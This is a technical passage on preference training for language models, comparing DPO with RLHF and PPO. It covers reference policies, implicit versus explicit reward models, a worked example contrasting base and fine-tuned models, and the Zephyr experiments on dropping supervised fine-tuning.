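PPO also spends a lot of time generating responses one token at a time. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), this is PPO's main bottleneck, and DPO, which skips this step, runs much like supervised fine-tuning. But DPO can't explore beyond the responses in its dataset. PPO may generate a response better than any in the comparisons and reinforce it, provided the reward model scores it well.

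DPO also cannot use a prompt without a labelled pair of responses. InstructGPT's third stage used only such prompts, but the limitation may matter less than that suggests. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that unlabelled prompts resembling the test questions improved PPO's results in mathematics but made little or no difference to its overall performance.

With RLHF, a developer can check the reward model before it influences the policy, and can reuse it later to train another policy or to pick the best of several responses. DPO produces a score too, and the code that Rafailov and colleagues published returns these implicit rewards along with the loss. But this score forms only as the policy is trained, so a developer can't check it beforehand, and using it later requires keeping both the trained policy and the reference policy. It may also be weaker. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of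 how well reward models handle diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter DPO model averaged 55.4, while the best explicit reward model listed, which is of similar size, averaged 70.0. The two had different training data, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to DPO.

### What the theorem requires of the reference policy

Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables loses no generality. Any reward function, after a suitable constant is subtracted for each prompt, equals β log( π / π_ref ) for exactly one policy π. The proof requires β to be positive and the reference policy to give every response a probability above zero. It does not require supervised fine-tuning. A base model meets the second condition as well as an SFT model does, because both compute their next-token probabilities with softmax, a function that never returns exactly zero.

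The choice of reference policy still matters, because the optimal policy π* is a reweighting of the reference policy. With β at 0.1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 22,000. If the better response starts out a million times less probable, it is still about 45 times less probable under π*. An RLHF policy trained perfectly with the same reward and reference policy would have the same defect.

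The theorem also doesn't establish that training will find the right policy. Its proof allows the policy to be any distribution over responses, but a neural network with a fixed number of weights can't represent all of them. Gopalan and colleagues built a small example of this problem, with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable number, θ. Raising θ makes the first response more probable and the second less probable. The starting policy gives each response a probability of one third, and nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. Labellers usually prefer the first, so DPO raises θ, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. With β at 10, the three probabilities end at about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. A reward model that can score each response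 separately would learn the correct order given enough data, and reinforcement learning would then lower θ.

A policy with one adjustable number is much simpler than a language model, so the example shows only that the failure is possible. The failure occurs even though the reference policy covers all three responses equally and the preferences contain no errors beyond those the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

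Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out more generally when RLHF and DPO should perform differently. With unlimited data, they perform equally well if the reward model can represent people's true preferences and the policy can represent the optimum. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, because it learns the right reward and then finds the best policy available. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If both are too limited, either method can perform better.

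Shi and colleagues expect RLHF to have an advantage when data is limited, because an explicit reward model has the easier task of scoring finished responses. A DPO policy has to set the probability of each token, which depends on how good the likely continuations are, and the reference policy determines which continuations are likely. In a simplified two-token problem where only k of d features affect the reward, they prove that the reward model's error can shrink in proportion to (k log d)/n as the number of comparisons n grows, while DPO's shrinks only as d/n. In a small test with a fine-tuned 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons about helpfulness or safety, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO as the data got scarcer.

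### Why the pipeline still starts with fine-tuning

In the 2023 pipeline, the developer samples pairs of responses from the reference policy, has people label them, and trains the policy on the results. In practice, most developers want to use comparisons that are already published. Rafailov and colleagues reason that an SFT model usually generated the responses in such datasets, so the same model should be the reference policy. If it isn't available, they fine-tune a substitute on the preferred responses. They say this reduces the distribution shift between the model that generated the responses and DPO's reference policy.

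Supervised fine-tuning before direct preference optimisation is meant to make the reference policy resemble the source of the preference data. InstructGPT used it for other reasons, including teaching the model, through labellers' example answers, to treat a prompt as an instruction. A base model that had written the compared responses itself could serve as the reference policy without any supervised fine-tuning.

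A result from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, helps to explain why the match is useful. If the preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

Suppose β is 1. If the rejected responses come from the reference policy, π_ref and π_l cancel, and the trained policy reproduces the distribution of preferred responses. If they come from another model, the result is distorted wherever that model and the reference policy disagree. Pan and colleagues also note that DPO gives no direct signal about responses missing from the comparisons, which makes it more important that the dataset contains the kind of response the policy will write.

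The substitute reference only roughly matches the unknown model that wrote the responses. That model wrote both responses in each pair, but the substitute is fine-tuned only on the preferred ones and will lean towards them. Fine-tuning on both would presumably come closer to the original model, but would also teach the substitute to write the responses people disliked. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses therefore probably improves the starting policy as well as reducing the mismatch, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

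### Sentiment: comparisons sampled from the reference policy

Only the first of the three experiments followed the pipeline exactly. The task, much like the 2019 sentiment task, was to write a positive continuation of a film review from its first 2 to 8 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 on reviews from the film site IMDb and sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. A sentiment classifier, instead of human labellers, compared the continuations in all six possible pairs for each opening, giving 150,000 comparisons.

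Because the classifier defined the true reward, the researchers could measure how much reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference policy. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence.

Shi and colleagues suggest that PPO did badly because its reward model, a GPT-2 of the same size trained for three passes over the comparisons, was relatively weak. That can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's own scores as its reward. At least part of the gap must have come from PPO failing to optimise a good reward, even after the researchers had normalised the rewards and tuned its settings. The result is good evidence that DPO can optimise the shared objective well on a small model and a simple task, but weaker evidence about how DPO compares with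 a better-tuned PPO that uses a well-trained reward model.

### Reddit summaries: 61% against 57%

The second experiment used the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected on TL;DR. The starting policy was a public version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. A different model with similar training had produced the summaries in the comparisons. GPT-4 judged each policy's summaries against the human-written ones. When the policies always chose the most probable next token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. With more random sampling, PPO's performance could drop as far as that of plain GPT-J, while DPO's held up much better. Fine-tuning the starting policy further on the preferred summaries alone hardly improved it.

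A four-point gap is smaller than the effect of changing GPT-4's prompt. In direct comparisons with PPO, GPT-4 chose DPO's summary 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when the prompt also asked for conciseness. People chose DPO's summary 58% of the time, but that figure comes from 272 responses, so sampling error alone is about six points either way. DPO was probably at least as good as this PPO policy, but the size of any advantage is uncertain.

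The researchers then gave both policies news articles to summarise, with no further training. Against the reference summaries, DPO's summaries won 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. PPO had also trained on extra Reddit posts without comparisons, but these evidently didn't give it an advantage here.

### Dialogue: a reference policy made from the preferred responses

The third experiment is the most relevant to whether DPO needs a supervised stage, because no SFT model was available. It used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending with two responses from an unidentified language model and a label for the preferred one. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Pythia-2.8B on the preferred responses and used the result as both the starting policy and the reference policy for DPO.

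GPT-4 judged the DPO policy's answers better than the dataset's preferred responses more often than not. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone didn't achieve this, so the DPO stage improved on fine-tuning. The only method that came close was to sample 128 responses from the fine-tuned model for every question and keep the one that a reward model scored highest, which takes far too much computation for ordinary use.

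The dataset's preferred responses were sometimes a weak standard. When asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO policy answered nine but then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's preferred response was "11", which is incorrect, but GPT-4 picked it and called it accurate.

There was no proper comparison with PPO. The researchers tried a public model that others had trained with PPO on the same dataset, but found no prompt or sampling temperature with which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. This most likely reflects a poor training run. The model was also a different size, as the name of the one they link to suggests about 6 billion parameters. They instead used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, because the two methods had performed similarly on TL;DR.

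All three DPO policies therefore started from a fine-tuned model and used a fine-tuned model as their reference. Base Pythia-2.8B, prompted with two example dialogues, appears only as a baseline. The experiments did not include DPO started directly from that base model, PPO started from the same fine-tuned Pythia, or a base starting policy combined with a fine-tuned reference. The dialogue result shows that a developer can make a usable reference policy from the comparisons themselves, but not how much worse DPO would have done without one.

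### Explicit and implicit rewards on unfamiliar responses

Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalises compared with an explicit reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit reward models and DPO's implicit ones from three instruction-tuned models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They then measured how often each scored the response that people or GPT-4 had preferred higher than the alternative. On new examples from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of experiments. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 points on average and 7 at most.

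Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained pairs of reward models that shared training data, the Bradley–Terry loss and an initial language model, and differed only in how they computed the score. They used six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated each run three times.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
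|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Chat responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did badly when the subject was familiar but the wording was new, yet it did as well as the explicit reward or better when the subject changed. This partly conflicts with the earlier results, in which the implicit reward did about as well as the explicit reward on new examples from the same dataset and worse almost everywhere else. The two studies used different models, datasets and training settings, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters. In both studies, the explicit reward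 was usually more accurate on unfamiliar responses within general chat.

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to how a training example changes each score. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response. Two responses with the same meaning tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one usually raises the score of the other. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens. If training makes "Yes" more probable as the first word of a reply, the other possible first words must share less probability. "Certainly" may become less probable as a result, so a reply that starts with it can get a lower implicit reward even if it means the same thing.

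They tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The training data ranked four fixed ways of agreeing above four fixed ways of disagreeing, and both the explicit and the implicit reward models learned to rank those responses perfectly. On paraphrases of the same eight responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models nearly always preferred the disagreement and were right only about 2% of the time. Because a DPO policy's implicit reward reflects how training changed each response's probability, this error means that training had made paraphrased agreement less probable relative to paraphrased disagreement.

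Another proposed explanation was that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same network must also be able to write good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The implicit reward models told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new examples, slightly better than the explicit models' 98.0%, yet they never generated a valid route. So a network can learn an accurate implicit reward without learning to generate correct responses. The researchers also tried leaving the reference policy out of the implicit reward, but this didn't explain the gap either.

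All these figures measure how accurately a reward ranks pairs, which is only loosely connected to how good a policy it produces. To test policy quality directly, Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO, had it answer new prompts, ranked the answers with one of the two rewards, and ran DPO again on the ranked answers. After two rounds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares its answers with GPT-4's, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

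A supervised starting model seems unlikely to remove the weakness. All the models in the two main comparisons had already been instruction-tuned. Two of the four models in the agreement test, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B, were base models, and the implicit rewards failed on the paraphrases whichever kind of model they started from.

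## One prompt worked through from an untuned and a fine-tuned model

A base model could in principle serve as the reference policy and write the responses that people compare, but it rarely answers the prompt. An invented example shows how this affects each stage.

Possible responses to the prompt "Why does bread go stale?" fall into three kinds. A is a good answer, explaining that starch in the bread slowly crystallises. B is a poor answer, saying only that bread dries out. C is any text that continues the prompt without answering it, such as more questions about cheese and milk. *RLSR* (2025) notes that base models often repeat themselves or extend the input.

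| Response | Probability, base model | Probability, SFT model | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good answer | 0.001 | 0.30 | 0 |
| B, poor answer | 0.004 | 0.60 | −2.197 |
| C, no answer | 0.995 | 0.10 | −4 |

By the Bradley–Terry formula, people prefer A to B 90% of the time, A to C 98% and B to C 86%. For simplicity, all responses of the same kind have the same reward. Real base models vary a lot in how often they answer, and 0.5% is a pessimistic choice.

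### Collecting 60,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer samples 60,000 pairs of responses to this prompt from one of the two models. The expected share of pairs that contain both A and B is twice the product of their probabilities, which is 0.0008% for the base model and 36% for the SFT model.

| Pair | From the base model | From the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 21,600 |
| A and C | 119 | 3,600 |
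| B and C | 478 | 7,200 |
| Two As or two Bs | 1 | 27,000 |
| Two Cs | 59,400 | 600 |

The base model's pairs do contain some indirect information about whether A beats B, because both are compared with C. A should win about 117 of its 119 comparisons with C, and B about 410 of its 478. Fitting one score to each kind of response would put A ahead of B by about 2.2 points, give or take 1.4.

Training does little to make a neural network learn this. Telling A and B apart, rather than giving them the same score, lowers the average loss by about 0.0002 on the base model's pairs and 0.14 on the SFT model's. Developers also spread their comparisons over thousands of prompts, so they would not have 119 comparisons of this kind for one question.

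A reward model trained on the base model's pairs can go wrong in four ways:

- Coverage is thin. The developer would need about 125,000 pairs to expect a single comparison between A and B.
- Labels between bad outputs are noisy. In the example, every label on a pair of Cs is a coin toss. Real non-answers differ a little, so the reward model would learn which non-answer people dislike less.
- The reward model can learn "looks like an answer" instead of quality. Nearly all the informative pairs set an answer against a non-answer, so any feature that separates the two will fit them, such as staying on the subject of bread.
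- The reward model has to extrapolate once the policy improves. A policy that has learned to answer writes mostly As and Bs, which the reward model has hardly seen.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a general point that covers the first and third faults: the source of the responses determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. It adds that labels become noisy when the two responses are too similar. GPT-2's labellers probably encountered the second fault in 2019, when they often had to choose among four inaccurate summaries.

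The same noise can affect reinforcement learning directly. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on training a Llama model to write formal descriptions of business processes. The training algorithm ranked several attempts at the same prompt against one another. Without supervised training on the task, the model's attempts were so uniformly poor that the rankings gave almost no information, and its syntax score stayed at 0.664. The version with supervised training scored 0.262 higher. Both versions started from an instruction-tuned model, so instruction tuning does not always give a model coverage of a specialised task.

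### Tests of reward models trained on untuned outputs

Direct tests seem to be rare. Two from 2023 come close, but neither used human labels for the untuned model's responses.

Yang, Klein and colleagues (*RLCD*, 2023) sampled pairs of replies from LLaMA-7B, an untuned model from Meta, and had the same model judge which was better. They trained a reward model on these judgements and tested it on 2,000 human comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. The reward model matched the human choice 60.6% of the time on helpfulness but only 35.6% on harmlessness, where guessing would give 50%. When a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA wrote and judged the replies, the figures were 66.2% and 45.7%.

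The paper argues that two replies to the same prompt are often about equally good or bad, so noise can overwhelm the useful signal. The remedy was to sample one reply from a prompt that described the assistant as, for example, harmless and the other from a prompt that described it as harmful, then label the first as preferred without judging either. With LLaMA-7B, this raised accuracy to 64.4% on helpfulness and 52.4% on harmlessness.

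LLaMA-7B's poor labelling also caused much of its failure. Yang and colleagues kept the new pairs but had LLaMA-7B relabel them. GPT-4 preferred the policies trained on the automatic labels to those trained on LLaMA-7B's labels about 86% of the time on both kinds of prompt. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the two ways of labelling worked about equally well. People might therefore have labelled the original pairs well enough to train a better reward model.

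Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, put example conversations before each prompt so that untuned LLaMA models would answer it. They ranked the responses without human judges, by assuming that a larger model with more or better examples writes the better one. A reward model trained on the 13,687 comparisons left after filtering agreed with human judgements of helpfulness 65.2% of the time, the same as one trained on 11,738 human comparisons. A reward model trained on the full human dataset of 43,835 comparisons agreed 71.8% of the time.

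This result depended on filtering. One filter removed evasive responses and many pairs in which the supposedly better response was unusually short, often because generation had failed. Without this filter, accuracy fell to 55.5%, below the 59.4% achieved by always choosing the longer response. The untuned models' outputs were useful only after the researchers had prompted for answers and removed many of the failures.

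Neither project runs the test that the bread example needs, a comparison of base-model and SFT-model outputs under the same labels. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* includes a related test with a weak supervised model, a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B. The researchers trained one reward model on that model's own responses and another on UltraFeedback, which *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (2024) describes as a collection of about 64,000 instructions with four responses each from various language models. A stronger reward model supplied all the labels.

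| Source of the training pairs | Accuracy on the weak model's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| The weak model | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A reward model trained on one weak model's outputs was therefore 13 points less accurate on other models' responses than one trained on responses like those. This supports the concern about extrapolation. The gap could be larger for a base model whose outputs are mostly non-answers, but none of these studies measured that.

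### Optimising a perfect reward

Now suppose that the developer somehow has a perfect reward model. The choice of reference policy still affects the result, because the best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. For the bread prompt, this gives:

| β | Reference policy | A | B | C | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base | 5% | 2% | 93% | 0.2 |
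| 1 | SFT | 81% | 18% | 0.5% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | Base | 72% | 4% | 24% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | SFT | 98% | 2% | 0.01% | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | Base | 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.01% | 6.9 |
| 0.25 | SFT | 99.97% | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 1.2 |

With β at 1, the best policy from the base reference still fails to answer 93% of the time. A smaller β solves this, and by 0.25 the two references lead to nearly the same policy. But to produce A every time, the policy must move 6.9 nats from the base model, because A becomes 1,000 times more probable, and only 1.2 nats from the SFT model.

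The extra distance would be harmless with a perfect reward, but an actual reward model has to correctly score responses that made up 0.1% of what the base model wrote. The distance doesn't guarantee wrong scores, since the 2019 sentiment policies moved even further and still did well with offline labels, though on a much simpler task.

Reinforcement learning also can't reinforce response A until the model samples it. If a share F of a model's responses falls below some standard of quality, the chance that at least one of K samples meets the standard is 1 − F^K, a formula used in *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026). With eight samples, about as many as InstructGPT's training drew per prompt, the chance of getting response A at least once is 0.8% from the base model and 94% from the SFT model.

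Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this problem with a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the best policy's probability of a response and the reference policy's. It is roughly the number of draws needed before a good response appears. In the bread example, as β approaches zero, the coefficient approaches 1,000 for the base model and 3.3 for the SFT model. The paper proves for a simplified class of policies that clever exploration can greatly reduce the number of responses that need scoring. But exploration can't reduce the number of samples below about the coverage coefficient or e^(R/β), whichever is smaller, where R is the maximum reward.

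Training can be slow even when the reward model scores every response accurately. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that the time needed to raise the average reward is at least proportional to the reward variance under the starting policy raised to the power −1/3. The variance is 0.029 under the base model, where almost every sample is a C with the same score, and 1.54 under the SFT model. Other things being equal, the minimum training time is therefore about four times as long from the base model as from the SFT model.

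These calculations treat the bread prompt in isolation. In practice, a policy that learns to answer one question becomes more likely to answer others. Reinforcing B also helps by moving the policy away from C, even though B is a poor answer. A base model that gives good answers 0.1% of the time on each prompt might therefore improve much faster than in this example.

### DPO when every comparison is between answers

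Under DPO, gaps in the comparisons affect the policy directly. Suppose the developer uses a published dataset in which tuned models wrote all the responses, so every pair compares A with B. Suppose also that the base model is both the starting policy and the reference policy.

With β at 1, the loss is lowest when A's implicit reward is 2.197 above B's. The reference odds of A against B are 1 to 4, and this difference in reward multiplies them by nine, so the trained policy should produce A 2.25 times as often as B. The loss doesn't depend on C's probability, so a policy with 0.35% A, 0.15% B and 99.5% C fits the data as well as one with 60% A, 26.7% B and 13.3% C. With the SFT model as the reference, the ratio of A to B should be 4.5, and the loss still doesn't depend on C's probability.

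How the network links the responses determines which of these policies training reaches. If each kind of response had its own adjustable score, the gradient would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. From the base model, training would end at 0.30% A, 0.13% B and 99.57% C, so non-answers would become slightly more common. From the SFT model, it would end at 75% A, 17% B and 8% C. The loss does not constrain C's probability in either case, but C is rare in the SFT model from the start.

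A real language model uses the same weights for every response, so C's probability can move a long way in either direction. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this can help. The features of one response are the average of the features of two others. If people prefer this middle response to one of the outer ones, training can raise the probability of the other outer response, even though it isn't in the data. This is an improvement if the unseen response is the best of the three.

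The unseen response can also be bad. In an example from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), the reference policy produces each of two responses half the time and never produces a third. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. A policy that produces the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss. RLHF cannot reach this policy because its penalty for producing a response that the reference policy never produces is infinite.

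This example is somewhat artificial, because a language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) uses three responses with reference probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, where the first is preferred to the second. The DPO loss can approach zero as these probabilities move to 0.2, 0 and 0.8, even though the preferred response has become less likely. Both examples assume that people always prefer the first response to the second. Song and colleagues drop that assumption and prove that a DPO policy can still move without limit from a reference that fails to cover some responses, even when its implicit reward is nearly correct on the data. An RLHF policy stays within 2R/β nats of the reference if every reward score lies between −R and R.

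These proofs show only that bad solutions exist. In a small test with eight prompts and eight responses, Xu and colleagues found that DPO sometimes raised the probability of a response outside the training data, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also gave some unseen responses high scores, but the KL penalty kept PPO from exploiting them.

Yin and colleagues also tracked probabilities while training code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred response, the rejected response and the similar responses they tracked. Like earlier work, they suggest that the lost probability goes to whatever response was already most probable. In a base model, that response could easily be a non-answer.

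RLHF's KL penalty would not solve this problem for a base model, because it keeps the policy close to a reference that rarely answers. The penalty helps more when the reference is good. Song and colleagues added a KL penalty to DPO, calculated on new samples from the policy. They tested it on Reddit summaries with fine-tuned Pythia models. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the divergence from the reference fell from 69 to 49 nats, and the win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose from 44% to 50.5%.

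Adding comparisons that include C would fix its probability. With enough of them, DPO would reach the same policy as RLHF with a perfect reward. With the base model as reference and β = 1, that policy still gives non-answers 93% of the time, so the developer would also have to lower β or change the reference policy.

### Good comparisons without supervised fine-tuning

The reward model's faults come from the responses in the comparisons, and supervised fine-tuning is only one way to improve those responses. Prompting with examples is probably the alternative that needs the fewest resources. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) describes a prompt for untuned models that contains general instructions and the same three examples for every question.

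The quality of the examples matters a lot. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare prompted LLaMA models with Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions with answers from InstructGPT. GPT-4 judged the answers to 80 questions twice, once in each order.

| Untuned model and examples | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, five standard examples | 15 | 17 | 128 |
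| 30 billion parameters, five standard examples | 39 | 21 | 100 |
| 7 billion parameters, three improved examples | 52 | 14 | 94 |
| 30 billion parameters, three improved examples | 77 | 13 | 70 |

Better examples helped the small model more than making it four times as large did. Even so, the prompted 7-billion-parameter model lost to the fine-tuned one nearly twice as often as it won.

Prompts that ask for good and bad responses don't always produce them. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) notes that a model's limited grasp of instructions and the randomness of sampling can make the supposedly good response the worse of the two. Its method therefore also scores each response.

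Good comparisons also don't determine how the policy responds when the examples are missing from its prompt. The developer can keep the examples in the prompts of both the policy and the reference policy, which makes the inputs longer, or train the policy to answer without them. Kim and colleagues trained the policy. They had a prompted untuned model write about 20,000 conversations, using their reward model to select the best of four responses at each turn. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on these conversations and ran PPO. People no longer had to write thousands of example answers, but the supervised stage remained.

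Yang and colleagues ran PPO directly from untuned LLaMA-7B. On the helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to the original model 91% of the time, and human raters also clearly preferred it. Every prompt was a conversation in which the assistant was about to reply, which probably made a plain continuation much less likely than in the bread example. The result shows that PPO can work from a base model when the format already encourages an answer, but not whether a supervised start would have worked better.

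The developer could also sample many responses from the base model and filter out non-answers automatically. The remaining responses would be 20% A and 80% B, so 32% of pairs would contain one of each, close to the SFT model's 36%. But collecting 60,000 pairs this way would take about 24 million samples, and someone would first have to build the filter.

More sophisticated sampling doesn't necessarily avoid this problem. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) sometimes draws one response from a version of the policy shifted towards high implicit rewards and the other from a version shifted towards low ones. When DPO begins, every implicit reward is zero, so both versions are identical to the starting policy and the method can't make A more common in the first round.

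A developer can also use responses from other models, such as those in UltraFeedback. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* reports a test in which UltraFeedback supplied the pairs for a quarter of the prompts and the weak model supplied the rest. The reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback responses was 73.2%, ten points higher than with the weak model's pairs alone, while its accuracy on the weak model's own responses fell by only 0.4 points. A reward model for a base policy would presumably also benefit from training on both the policy's own responses and other models' responses, because one trained only on other models' responses would not score C reliably.

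The borrowed responses don't have to be better than the policy's own. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis (2025)* used responses from Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes to train Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model. Supervised fine-tuning on those responses helped only when they came from a stronger model than the one being trained, but preference training helped even when the preferred responses came from a weaker model, although the weakest gave smaller gains. The SFT model could already answer prompts, so the results don't show that borrowed comparisons would be enough for a base model.

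## Zephyr and later tests: DPO with the supervised stage removed

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face tested whether borrowed comparisons are enough to turn a base model into a small chat model. They trained the same base model in four ways to see which stages it needed. The run that used DPO without a supervised stage scored far below the others, apparently in part because the model could not end its answers.

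### Four training runs on Mistral 7B

All four runs started from Mistral 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. The supervised examples came from UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million conversations generated by GPT-3.5. An initial model trained on the whole collection made capitalisation errors and began answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when someone asked how to clean a car. The researchers corrected the capitalisation and filtered the collection to about 200,000 conversations.

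The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, whose responses GPT-4 had rated. For each prompt, the researchers took the response with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. They did not sample any responses from the model they were training.

| Training, one pass over each dataset | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76% |
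| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on UltraFeedback's best responses | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |

On MT-Bench, a model answers a question and a follow-up question, and GPT-4 rates the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 questions without follow-ups, and the score is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

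DPO alone scored 55 points lower than SFT alone on AlpacaEval. The standard errors are below two points, so this gap is not sampling noise. The benefit of adding DPO after SFT is less certain. The paper describes a large increase on both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, but the AlpacaEval scores differ by only 0.42 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 on each. The released Zephyr model, trained with three passes of DPO instead of one, did clearly better, scoring 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60% on AlpacaEval.

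The extra supervised training on UltraFeedback's best responses lowered both scores, although the paper says it made no difference. So the benefit of DPO after SFT probably didn't come from imitating the preferred responses.

Tunstall and colleagues conclude that without SFT, models "are not able to learn at all from feedback". Their results can't establish this, because the paper gives no score for the base Mistral 7B. The DPO-only model scored 4.76 on MT-Bench, well above the 2.75 of StableLM-Tuned-α, a supervised model of the same size, and not far below the 5.17 of Falcon-Instruct, a supervised model with 40 billion parameters. The DPO-only model was a poor chat model, but it may have been much better than the base model it started from.

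### Answers that do not stop

After reading the DPO-only model's MT-Bench answers, Tunstall and colleagues report that it had trouble learning the chat template, the special markers that show where the system's instructions, the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. In the example they print, the model is first asked what position a runner is in after overtaking the second person in a race, and where the overtaken person is now. It answered that the runner is second and the other person third, then kept writing the system, user and assistant markers in sequence with nothing between them.

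On this question, the model trained with both stages gave the same answer, word for word, and differed only in stopping after it.

The follow-up question changes "second person" to "last person". The DPO-only model answered that the runner is now last and the overtaken person second to last, which can't be right, because overtaking people puts them behind you. The other model's answer put the runner just ahead of the last person, which is at least consistent with overtaking. Neither answer pointed out that nobody is behind the last person to overtake them. The answers therefore also differed in quality, but the stray markers from the first answer were presumably still in the DPO-only model's conversation and may have made its second answer worse.

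The DPO loss does little to teach a model where to stop. Suppose that both responses in a comparison end with a marker that closes the assistant's turn, and that the base model gives this marker a probability of 0.01 after a finished answer. If training raises that probability to 0.9 after both responses, it adds log(0.9/0.01), or 4.5, to the log-ratio of each. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it doesn't change. The same increase in probability would reduce the supervised fine-tuning loss on that token from 4.6 to 0.1. A model trained with DPO may still learn to produce the marker, but only as a side effect of other changes to its weights.

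This failure accounts for an unknown share of the 55-point gap. The share could be large, possibly most of the gap, because a judge comparing two answers will often reject one that ends in a long string of markers, even if the text before them is good. Cutting every response at the first stray marker and having GPT-4 judge it again would have been a simple check, but the paper reports no such test.

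The DPO-only run also had much less training. Its peak learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 5 × 10⁻⁷, 40 times lower than in the supervised stage. A rate that low suits a model that needs only small adjustments, but a base model that has to learn an unfamiliar template may need a higher rate or more passes through the data. The researchers report using neither for this run.

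They also changed the starting policy and the reference policy together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They didn't run DPO from a model fine-tuned only on UltraFeedback's preferred responses, which Rafailov and colleagues recommend when no suitable SFT model exists. That run would have shown whether the comparisons alone contain enough material for both stages.

### The claim to replicate InstructGPT

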